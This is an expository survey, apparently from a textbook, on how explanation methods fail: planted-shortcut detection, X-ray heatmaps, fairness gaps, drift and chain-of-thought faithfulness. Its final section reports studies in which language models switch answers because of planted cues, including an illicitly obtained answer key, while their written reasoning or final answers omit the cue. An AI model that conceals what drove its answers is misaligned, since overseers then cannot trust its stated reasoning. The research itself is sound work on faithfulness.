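A developer who checks her own model has no reason to hide its flaws, but she may not know what to look for. She can test directly for a shortcut she suspects, such as a hospital tag. A shortcut nobody suspects is harder to find, and many developers hope that explanations will reveal it.

Much of the hope that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut comes from an early experiment with LIME by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning then looked at ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labelled a husky. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The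 number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The explanations clearly helped, but the shortcut was not hard to guess. Twelve students had named it before they saw any explanation, and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues to it. A second experiment in the same paper is better evidence that explanations can reveal an unexpected shortcut. A classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned from author names and message headers. It scored 94% on other posts but only 57% on websites about the same subjects. A second classifier, trained without many of these words, scored 89% and 69%. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both usually picked the second, although its test accuracy was lower. Most people can see that an author's name is a poor guide to a text's subject, but the workers also had a better classifier for comparison,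 which an engineer with a single model lacks.

### Models with a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone find a shortcut they do not already know about in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted each shortcut by altering the training images of only one class, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group. For other models, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

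A model may ignore a planted shortcut, so the researchers checked each one. Let $x$ be an image without the signal that the model $f$ does not assign to the altered class $j$, and let $x^+$ be the same image with the signal added. The spurious score is

$$P\big[f(x^+)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big]$$

which is the share of such images that move into class $j$ when the signal appears. A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The tests therefore concern strong shortcuts, which should be the easiest to find.

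The researchers compared pairs of feature attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and usually near 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hospital tag. Each cell shows the range for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, followed by the value for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network.

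| Measure | Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Flawed model on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.47–0.51; 0.76 | 0.71–0.79; 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Flawed and normal models on an untagged image | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.32–0.35; 0.66 | 0.39–0.42; 0.64 |
| False alarm | Flawed and normal models on a tagged image | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.45–0.47; 0.69 | 0.59–0.68; 0.73 |
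| False alarm (ideal map) | Normal model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.46–0.56; 0.61 | 0.41–0.48; 0.63 | 0.73–0.77; 0.81 |

A high known-signal score means that someone who looks at a tagged image will probably see the tag highlighted. The methods scored fairly well on the tag and the stripes but only 0.13 to 0.35 on the blurred background, so even someone who suspected the blur would have found little in the maps to confirm it.

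The maps of normal models also highlighted the tag, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a model uses it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 against the ideal map when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. An engineer who took the highlighted tag as proof would have rejected normal models as readily as flawed ones.

The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of an engineer who has only ordinary images and does not know about the tag. A high score means that the flawed model's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal unknown shortcuts, but the scores support this directly only for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the similarity was weak by the researchers' own scale, so the flawed model's maps differed from the normal model's. An engineer might still miss the problem. Gradient maps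 are grainy, and the maps of two normal models might differ just as much, but none of the measures compares two normal models. The engineer would also have no normal model for comparison, so she would have to recognise the problem from the flawed model's map alone.

The similarity index itself may be unreliable. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measures to heatmaps made of random noise. These scored 0.965 for a known signal and 0.996 on the other two measures, almost the same as ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the index probably depends heavily on how researchers scale the maps. It is therefore risky to draw strong conclusions from a score of 0.4 or 0.7 alone.

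The other explanation types had a similar weakness. TCAV, the concept method, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between flawed and normal models. A program that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments separated the tag from its surroundings in only a quarter of the examples. Influence functions ranked tagged training images highly if the test image also had a tag, so the user had to choose a tagged test image.

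### What 200 participants noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
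|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the flawed model's median rating, but only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. These differences were statistically significant, so explanations had some effect on people who did not know about the shortcut. Influence functions also lowered the normal model's rating to 3, so they made participants more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

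### Confirming a suspicion

How well an engineer can use these methods depends on what she already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise her to explain images that contain the suspected signal and the output class that the signal predicts. Someone with no suspicion can only look at a sample and hope that it includes the signal. If the signal is a tag that appears in 2% of images, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of including no tagged images. She would need about 150 images for a 95% chance of including at least one, and she would still have to notice the tag.

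Once she suspects the tag, she no longer needs an explanation. She can calculate the spurious score by pasting the tag onto images and counting how many predictions change. This measures the model's reliance on the tag directly, whereas a map can highlight a tag that the model ignores. Explanations would therefore be most useful for suggesting what to test, but the evidence for them is weakest for that use.

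Some unsuspected shortcuts do show up on ordinary images. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures in which every car had a small white square in the top-left corner. The network was right on 98% of test pictures with the square and 63% without it. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap by adding up the feature maps in a late layer, weighted by their gradients. On pictures without the square, its brightest point was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for an ordinary saliency map. A bright patch over an empty corner might make an engineer suspicious. But Grad-CAM probably worked here because the square was always in the same place, so its absence was also informative.

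False alarms are a problem for the most famous demonstration after the wolves. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the pixels. It highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark was indeed more common on horses than on cars. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

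Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, no pictures did. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture with probability 0.92 on similar data, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

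Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether or not the watermark had predicted the class in the network's training data. They highlighted it even for networks trained without watermarks. Among the networks trained with watermarks, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

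Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network with default settings. They also ignored whether attributions were positive or negative, and using that information might have separated the groups better. Their results show that the highlighted watermark was weak evidence until someone counted how often it appeared in each class, but not that Lapuschkin and colleagues were wrong about the horses. An engineer who tests every highlighted object before drawing a conclusion can tolerate many false alarms.

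### Signs that a classifier can detect

Cardozo and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, all on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a model with the shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give 0.5.

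The score has a basis in information theory. An ideal classifier would have an average loss of

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if flawed and normal models produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. Unlike the similarity index, it puts heatmaps, concepts and training examples on the same scale, and random explanations score about 0.5.

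The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On flat shapes, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and a method that finds influential training examples scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On three-dimensional shapes, Integrated Gradients scored at least 0.98, even for images that had no planted signal and came from classes the signal had never marked. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

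The two papers differ mainly because Adebayo and colleagues ask whether an explanation would alert a person to a flaw, while Cardozo and colleagues ask whether it contains any trace of one. The classifier was also trained on 140 labelled models, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect, so it was not really detecting an unknown shortcut. To build such a detector for a real system, an engineer would have to guess the shortcut and plant it in dozens of models. Even then, the detector would report that a model was flawed without identifying the shortcut. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays, so accuracy could be much lower in practice.

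Other researchers look for patterns across many explanations, because a shortcut that is easy to miss in one may be obvious in a group. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar attribution maps automatically, then inspected the groups by eye. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a test of a program that looks for recurring concepts. The test used five planted correlations, four of which the models learned as shortcuts. The program clearly identified three of the four, described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound, and gave no false alarms. This is encouraging evidence that explanations can suggest unsuspected shortcuts, though it comes from only four cases.

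Candidates found in this way still need testing. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with training texts that contain a suspicious cue but don't have the label it suggests. If the model predicts that label significantly more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, the method keeps the cue for further tests.

### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

Doctors and developers often use heatmaps to check whether a network looks at the diseased part of an image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. A map scored a hit when its brightest point lay inside the area that other radiologists had outlined. On average, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists', and for lung lesions it was 66% lower. It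 did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. However, its overlap with the outlined area was better than the radiologists' for two findings.

The networks were excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues explain that this low hit rate is hard to interpret because it could have several causes. The network may use something other than the device, in which case the heatmap is a correct warning. Or the network may use the device while the heatmap highlights the wrong place, and a developer who trusted the heatmap would reject a sound model. Both problems could also occur together.

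Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) found a similar gap in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, against 88.8% for radiologists. They also tested whether heatmaps reveal individual errors, using X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals in California and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

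Each flag's score was the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A uniform map scores 1. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. At the training hospital, the probability that a correct flag scored higher than a wrong one was 0.48, about the same as guessing. When flags were ranked by the network's own confidence instead, that probability was 0.65. Adding the heatmap score to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011, and made it slightly worse in Vietnam.

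The structure of the convolutional network helps to explain this. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, and apart from a constant factor, its map $M$ satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z-b)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width, $z$ is the score for the finding and $b$ is a constant. The map spreads out over the image the same evidence that the score adds up. If the network is confident and wrong, it has found strong evidence for the disease, usually in the chest, and the heatmap looks convincing. The maps did change when the researchers scrambled the network's final layers, so they depended on what it had learned, but this did not make them useful for finding errors.

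These errors need not come from shortcuts, and the score measures only how much of a heatmap falls on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that other features of heatmaps might be more useful.

### What a clean heatmap shows

Developers sometimes draw much stronger conclusions from heatmaps. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) reports applying seven attribution methods to chest X-rays with confirmed findings, and concludes that the model relies on relevant anatomy instead of confounders in the dataset. But a shortcut can lie in the same place as the disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. Saporta and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's maps have about 14 by 14 cells, stretched over images usually about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covers more than 140 pixels in each direction, which is often too coarse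 to separate a tube from the lung around it.

Other shortcuts have no particular location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. Such a network could produce a heatmap centred on the hip.

A clean heatmap is better evidence against a specific, visible shortcut. The image must contain the suspected feature, and the map must explain the class that the feature predicts. The evaluator also needs to know that the same method highlights the feature in a similar model that relies on it. If these conditions hold and the map does not highlight the feature, the evaluator has a reason to doubt that the model uses it for that image. The map is not evidence about other shortcuts or about images without the feature.

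A heatmap that highlights something irrelevant deserves more attention. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) found heatmaps that highlighted the dark corners of skin photographs, and suggested that doctors could ignore predictions with such maps. This is too hasty, because Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps can give false alarms, so the network may not be using the corners at all. A better test would be to cover the corners and run the network again.

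*Mask of Truth* applies this idea to chest X-rays and photographs of the retina by hiding parts of each image and checking whether networks can still classify it. If a network still detects a disease when the mask covers everything the disease affects, it must be using something else. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the masked images differ from those the network was trained on and it may fail for that reason alone.

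## Why can explanations fail for some groups or after the data change?

Evaluators usually report an explanation method's quality as an average over many cases, which can hide poor performance for a particular group. Suppose a bank explains its model with a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box. The surrogate matches the model's decision in 97% of cases for one group, which makes up 90% of applicants, but in only 77% of cases for the remaining 10%. Its overall fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree, is still 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. Yet it contradicts the black box in 23% of cases in the smaller group, more than seven times the 3% rate in the larger group.

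### How large are the gaps between groups?

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions without giving them the sex or race they would later compare. They then explained each prediction with LIME and checked whether its linear model predicted the same outcome. Average fidelity was above 85% throughout, but it differed between groups by the following numbers of percentage points:

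| Prediction and groups | Neural network: average gap between groups | Neural network: worst group's distance below average | Logistic regression: average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 20.6 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race (five groups) | 12.2 | 21.4 | 1.5 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending, by race (two groups) | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

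The worse-explained group can be the majority. With two groups, a group's distance below the average is the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. In the income data, the distance was 6.9 and the gap was 20.6, so the other group made up a third of the people. The worse-explained group made up the remaining two thirds, which in this dataset means men.

SHAP had no gap between groups, but only because its values always add up to the model's output, so it matches the model for everyone whether or not those values are useful. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, SHAP had gaps too.

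In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six explanation methods on credit, school and criminal justice data. For one measure, they added a little noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has probably left out something important. Across all their measures, 30 of 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in explanation quality between groups, when chance alone would produce about eight. Each test compared only five averages per group, so it could easily have missed real differences.

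The quality of explanations for text classifiers can also differ between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six attribution methods to five language models. Many of the test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words such as "she" and "he". Explanation quality differed significantly between male and female inputs in 72% of 5,040 comparisons. The difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small effect, in 55% of all comparisons.

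Dhaini and colleagues still found the differences when they trained models from scratch on the balanced pairs alone, so they concluded that the explanation methods were partly responsible. But the task in those pairs was to identify the gender, and a model could do this by looking for female words and answering "male" if it found none. Deleting "she" would then change the answer, but deleting "he" would not. Measures based on deleting words would therefore differ between the sexes even if every explanation were accurate.

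A company can add further differences between groups when it turns attributions into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to explain unfavourable credit, education and employment decisions from SHAP values. They either disclosed each person's protected attributes, such as sex or age, withheld them, or swapped one for another group's. Certain feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements, and these values were more common in some groups than in others. When given the attributes, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. These were often groups that have historically faced discrimination. Withholding the attributes mostly removed the differences in coverage and tone, but removing the differences in accuracy required a more faithful model.

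*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports differences in how language models justify decisions. The largest average difference, 0.82 standard deviations, was between religions, but it came from only 40 pairs of prompts based on eight templates.

### Why are explanations worse for some people?

Explanations can be less faithful to the model for one group than for another when a feature predicts the outcome differently in the two groups. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated data on two groups, changed one property of the data at a time, and measured the gap in LIME's fidelity. The gap reached 27.6 percentage points when the groups differed in this way. Giving the model fewer examples from one group had much less effect, with a gap of at most 1.6 points even when that group supplied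 only 5% of the training data.

That largest gap occurred with a neural network that did not receive group membership as an input. The other features almost revealed each person's group, so the network could still treat the groups differently. But it could probably do so only by changing its output sharply over a short range, which LIME's linear approximation cannot match. When the network received group membership directly, the gap fell to 5.9 points. For logistic regression, the gap stayed below one point, though a linear model that cannot learn the difference between the groups may also predict worse.

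Adding more people from a small group may therefore do little to improve explanations for that group. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained a decision-tree surrogate on equal numbers from each group, gaps between groups remained in most datasets. But the simulation's results do not always hold for real data. On US census incomes, Mhasawade and colleagues found that giving the network each person's sex slightly increased the gap, from 6.7 to 7.8 points.

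Some differences between groups' explanations accurately reflect how the model works. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may use more features for one group than for another, in which case faithful explanations for that group will be longer. Forcing all explanations to the same length would make some of them less faithful.

A baseline drawn mostly from the majority can also make explanations less useful to a minority. Suppose 10% of the toy bank's applicants are recent graduates, who average 1.3 years in their jobs, and the rest average 4.3 years, so the overall average is four years. A graduate with two years in her job gets 5 × (2 − 4) = −10 points for employment relative to all applicants, but 5 × (2 − 1.3) = +3.5 relative to other graduates. If the bank uses the overall baseline, it will tell nearly every graduate that short employment counted against them. This is accurate, but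 it does not help a graduate understand why the bank refused her and accepted other graduates.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) add that explanations can differ in how easily people can act on them. For example, seasonal workers can make little use of advice to stay in a job for three more years, even if it describes the model faithfully.

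### Good explanations of an unfair model

A model can be unfair even when its explanations are equally good for every group. If the toy bank deducted ten points from every woman's score, an explanation could describe this rule perfectly for both men and women. Popoola and Sheppard list the difference between fair explanations and a fair model as one of the field's fixed limits.

Equal fidelity can even hide discrimination. Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, and a surrogate agrees with it in 90% of cases for each sex. If all the surrogate's errors among men are refusals and all its errors among women are approvals, it approves 60% of both and appears fair. Balagopalan and colleagues proved the general rule. Write $B$ for the model's decision and $E$ for the surrogate's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let the approval gap be the men's approval rate minus the women's.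 Then

$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=\text{mean}_{\text{men}}(E-B)-\text{mean}_{\text{women}}(E-B)$$

In the example, both sides equal −20 percentage points. An auditor who uses a surrogate to look for discrimination therefore needs to check how many errors the surrogate makes in each group and in which direction.

Similar explanations across groups don't show that a model is fair either. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, studied a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It detected 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among white patients. Yet the ethnic groups' average heatmaps were very similar, scoring 0.89 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical.

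The heatmaps looked similar partly because Djoumessi and Berens compared only those for images that the network had classified correctly. This left out the missed cases, where the groups differed most. They also averaged the heatmaps within each group. On the same scale, individual heatmaps scored only 0.53 to 0.57 against their own group's average, so averaging removed much of the detail.

### What can change after release

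An explanation method can also work well for everyone at release and mislead people later. What goes wrong depends on what has changed:

| Change | Effect on the model | Effect on explanations | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population shifts | Same rule, possibly less accurate | Each can still be right, but average fidelity may fall | Different average scores and common reasons |
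| Developers update the model | Better or worse | Stored explanations may now be false | Nothing, unless someone recalculates them |
| The baseline goes stale | None | Correct comparison with an outdated population | Attributions that still add up |
| Inputs arrive that no test covered | Possibly wrong | Wrong, or faithful to a wrong output | Often an ordinary-looking explanation |

If the smaller group in the opening example grows from 10% to 40% of applicants, overall fidelity falls from 95% to 89%, although the model and the surrogate have not changed. A shift in the population can also change a model's average score. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a way to trace such a change to its sources, such as a rise in the share of loan applicants who have jobs. This can save an engineer from looking for a fault in a model that has not changed.

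In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) examined how a population shift affects explanations of a fraud detector. The detector learned from the earliest 60% of a set of transactions and scored the rest in four consecutive periods. In each period, between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution from the training data, but tests detected no change in how the features related to fraud. To measure the explanations' fidelity, Ozechi replaced each explanation's five top-ranked features with their median values from the training data and recorded how much the detector's score changed.

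Replacing the top five features moved the score 9.1% less in the last period than in the first, which Ozechi interprets as a loss of fidelity. But the top five features' share of total importance also fell, from about 18% to 17%, so replacing five features would have moved the score less even if the explanations were perfectly accurate. The real loss of fidelity may therefore be smaller.

Explanations made before a model is updated can fit the new model less well. Ozechi retrained a detector on newer data, then replaced the features that the old detector's explanations ranked highest. The new detector's score moved only 72% to 77% as far as it did when fresh explanations were used to choose the features. This shortfall did not grow over the four periods, and the old explanations still moved the score much further than random choices of features did. The experiment covered one dataset, one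 type of detector and one explanation method.

An outdated explanation can be false for a refused applicant. The toy bank correctly told her that three more years in her job would be enough. Suppose it then changes its rule to income plus two points per year, with a pass mark of 40. After three years she scores 30 + 8 = 38, and the bank refuses her again. Both rules refuse her original application, so comparing their decisions on it would not have shown that the advice was out of date.

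An update can also change a person's explanation when the model's behaviour around that person has not changed. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated three groups of patients and changed the formula for the outcome in only one of them. For a patient in another group, one SHAP value went from positive to negative, although the model's behaviour around that patient was the same. LIME's explanation changed much less. Gajewski and colleagues, who propose a rival method, call this a flaw in SHAP. The change occurs because SHAP compares the patient with the whole population, but a patient who saw the new value could easily conclude that the model now treated her differently.

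The baseline can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose the average applicant's income rises from £40,000 to £48,000, but the bank's software still uses the old figure. The software gives the original applicant −10 for income and −15 for employment, so employment comes first among her reasons. Against the current average, income should get −18 and come first. Checking that the attributions add up will not reveal the problem, because 60 − 10 − 15 and 68 − 18 − 15 both equal her score of 35. When the bank updates the baseline, many applicants' reasons will change even though its decisions do not.

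Inputs that no test covered can make both the model and the explanation wrong. Suppose a new application form records employment in months, so the applicant's one year becomes 12, which the model treats as years. Her score jumps to 90 and the bank approves the loan. SHAP gives employment 5 × (12 − 4) = +40, so long employment appears to be her main strength. This explanation is faithful to the model and sounds plausible, but it is false because she has been employed for only one year.

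Explanations can also become less faithful on unfamiliar inputs. In one simulation, Mhasawade and colleagues removed part of one group's range from the training data and tested on the full range. For a network that received group membership as an input, the gap in LIME's fidelity between groups was 4.5 points when the training data covered 20% of the range and 0.2 points when it covered the full range. Results on real data were again mixed. On census income data, the gap for networks that received each person's sex grew from 0.5 to 2.9 points as coverage improved.

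### Why stable explanations prove little

Explanations can stay the same even when a model's predictions are no longer correct, because most attribution methods use only the model, the input and the baseline, not the actual outcomes. Suppose a recession makes long-standing employees as likely to default as new ones. The toy bank's rule will still give five points per year of employment, and every applicant will get the same SHAP values as before. The explanations will still describe the rule correctly, but the rule will no longer be a good predictor of who repays.

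A model's feature rankings can stay stable while its performance declines. In Ozechi's fraud detector, the ranking of features by importance changed little from one period to the next, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83. Over the same four periods, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Someone who monitored only the rankings would have seen little sign of that decline.

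## Do language models' accounts of their own reasoning explain their answers?

Many researchers accept a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as an account of how it reached that answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 16 of 42 medical AI papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems treated this text as a way to interpret the model.

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

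Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model may write out reasoning before giving a decision, or it may give the decision first and justify it when asked. Both the reasoning and the justification are self-explanations, but they relate to the decision differently.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per pass through the network, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. A chain of thought written before the decision can therefore affect it, while a justification written afterwards cannot have done so. The model can produce such a justification just by continuing the text with reasons that fit the decision, whether or not those reasons played any part in making it.

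Even when a model writes its reasoning first, its decision may not depend on that reasoning. The application is still in the input when the model writes its decision, so the applicant's name could influence the outcome directly while the reasoning discusses only her income. The calculations inside the network may also favour a refusal before the model writes anything, and the reasoning may then only elaborate on a result that was already likely. Most of the calculation consists of operations on long lists of numbers, which a few paragraphs of English could not record in full.

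### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues (2023) started the most common line of tests with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it.

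Later researchers turned this into a standard procedure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours B. They count how many answers switch to B, and how many of those come with reasoning that mentions the professor. If 40 answers switch and the reasoning for 10 of them mentions the professor, the disclosure rate is 25%. They leave out answers that do not switch, because the cue had no visible influence on them to disclose.

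In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the study used six kinds of cue and found disclosure rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The five cues that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

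DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the wording of the cue and the choice of judge, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

Young's own data show how much the judge matters. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every switch, and so did a second procedure that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two gave these disclosure rates for the same answers:

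| Cue | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

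The professor cue has the second-lowest rate under one procedure and the highest under the other. The keyword search counts any reference to what the professor believes, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. If the reasoning mentions the professor and then argues for B on other grounds, the keyword search would probably count it and Claude probably would not, because a reader could learn from it that the cue was present but not that it changed the answer.

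Chance can also distort the rate, a problem that the evaluation organisation METR examined in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). In Anthropic's version of the test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the cue gave the correct answer to a question that the model had got wrong. But when METR ran the model twice on 198 science questions without any cue, it answered 52 wrongly the first time and got 16 of those right the second time. If a model switches to the right answer by chance, it has not used the cue and so has no influence to disclose. If 12 of the 40 switches in the earlier example would have happened anyway, and all ten mentions were among the other 28, the true rate would be 36% instead of 25%. Cues that point to a randomly chosen wrong answer, like Young's, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

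The test also covers only influences that someone thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts and found it in a fairly low percentage of responses. Some of the evidence was reasoning steps that the same model classified as illogical in a separate run.

### The part that users see

Reasoning models usually keep their chain of thought separate from the final answer, and users may see only the answer. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words connected with the cue, and found them on average in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is a crude measure because a model that restates the prompt will use the same words, but such restating cannot explain why the final answers leave the cue out.

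*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a cue influenced the answer. Models acknowledged the cue only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves about 32% where they acknowledged it in both. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the cue in about two thirds of cases. An applicant who receives the bank's final text is in this position, while the bank's engineers may be able to read the chain of thought.

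### Incomplete or false?

A chain of thought that omits a cue may still describe other parts of the model's reasoning correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful, because an account may leave out the cue just for brevity.

If so, a model that omits the cue once might mention it on another attempt. To check this, they sampled 128 responses to each question from three small models. Let $n$ be the number of responses that switched to the cued answer and $c$ the number of those that mentioned the cue. The chance that at least one of $k$ switched responses mentions it, averaged over questions, is

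$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathrm{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

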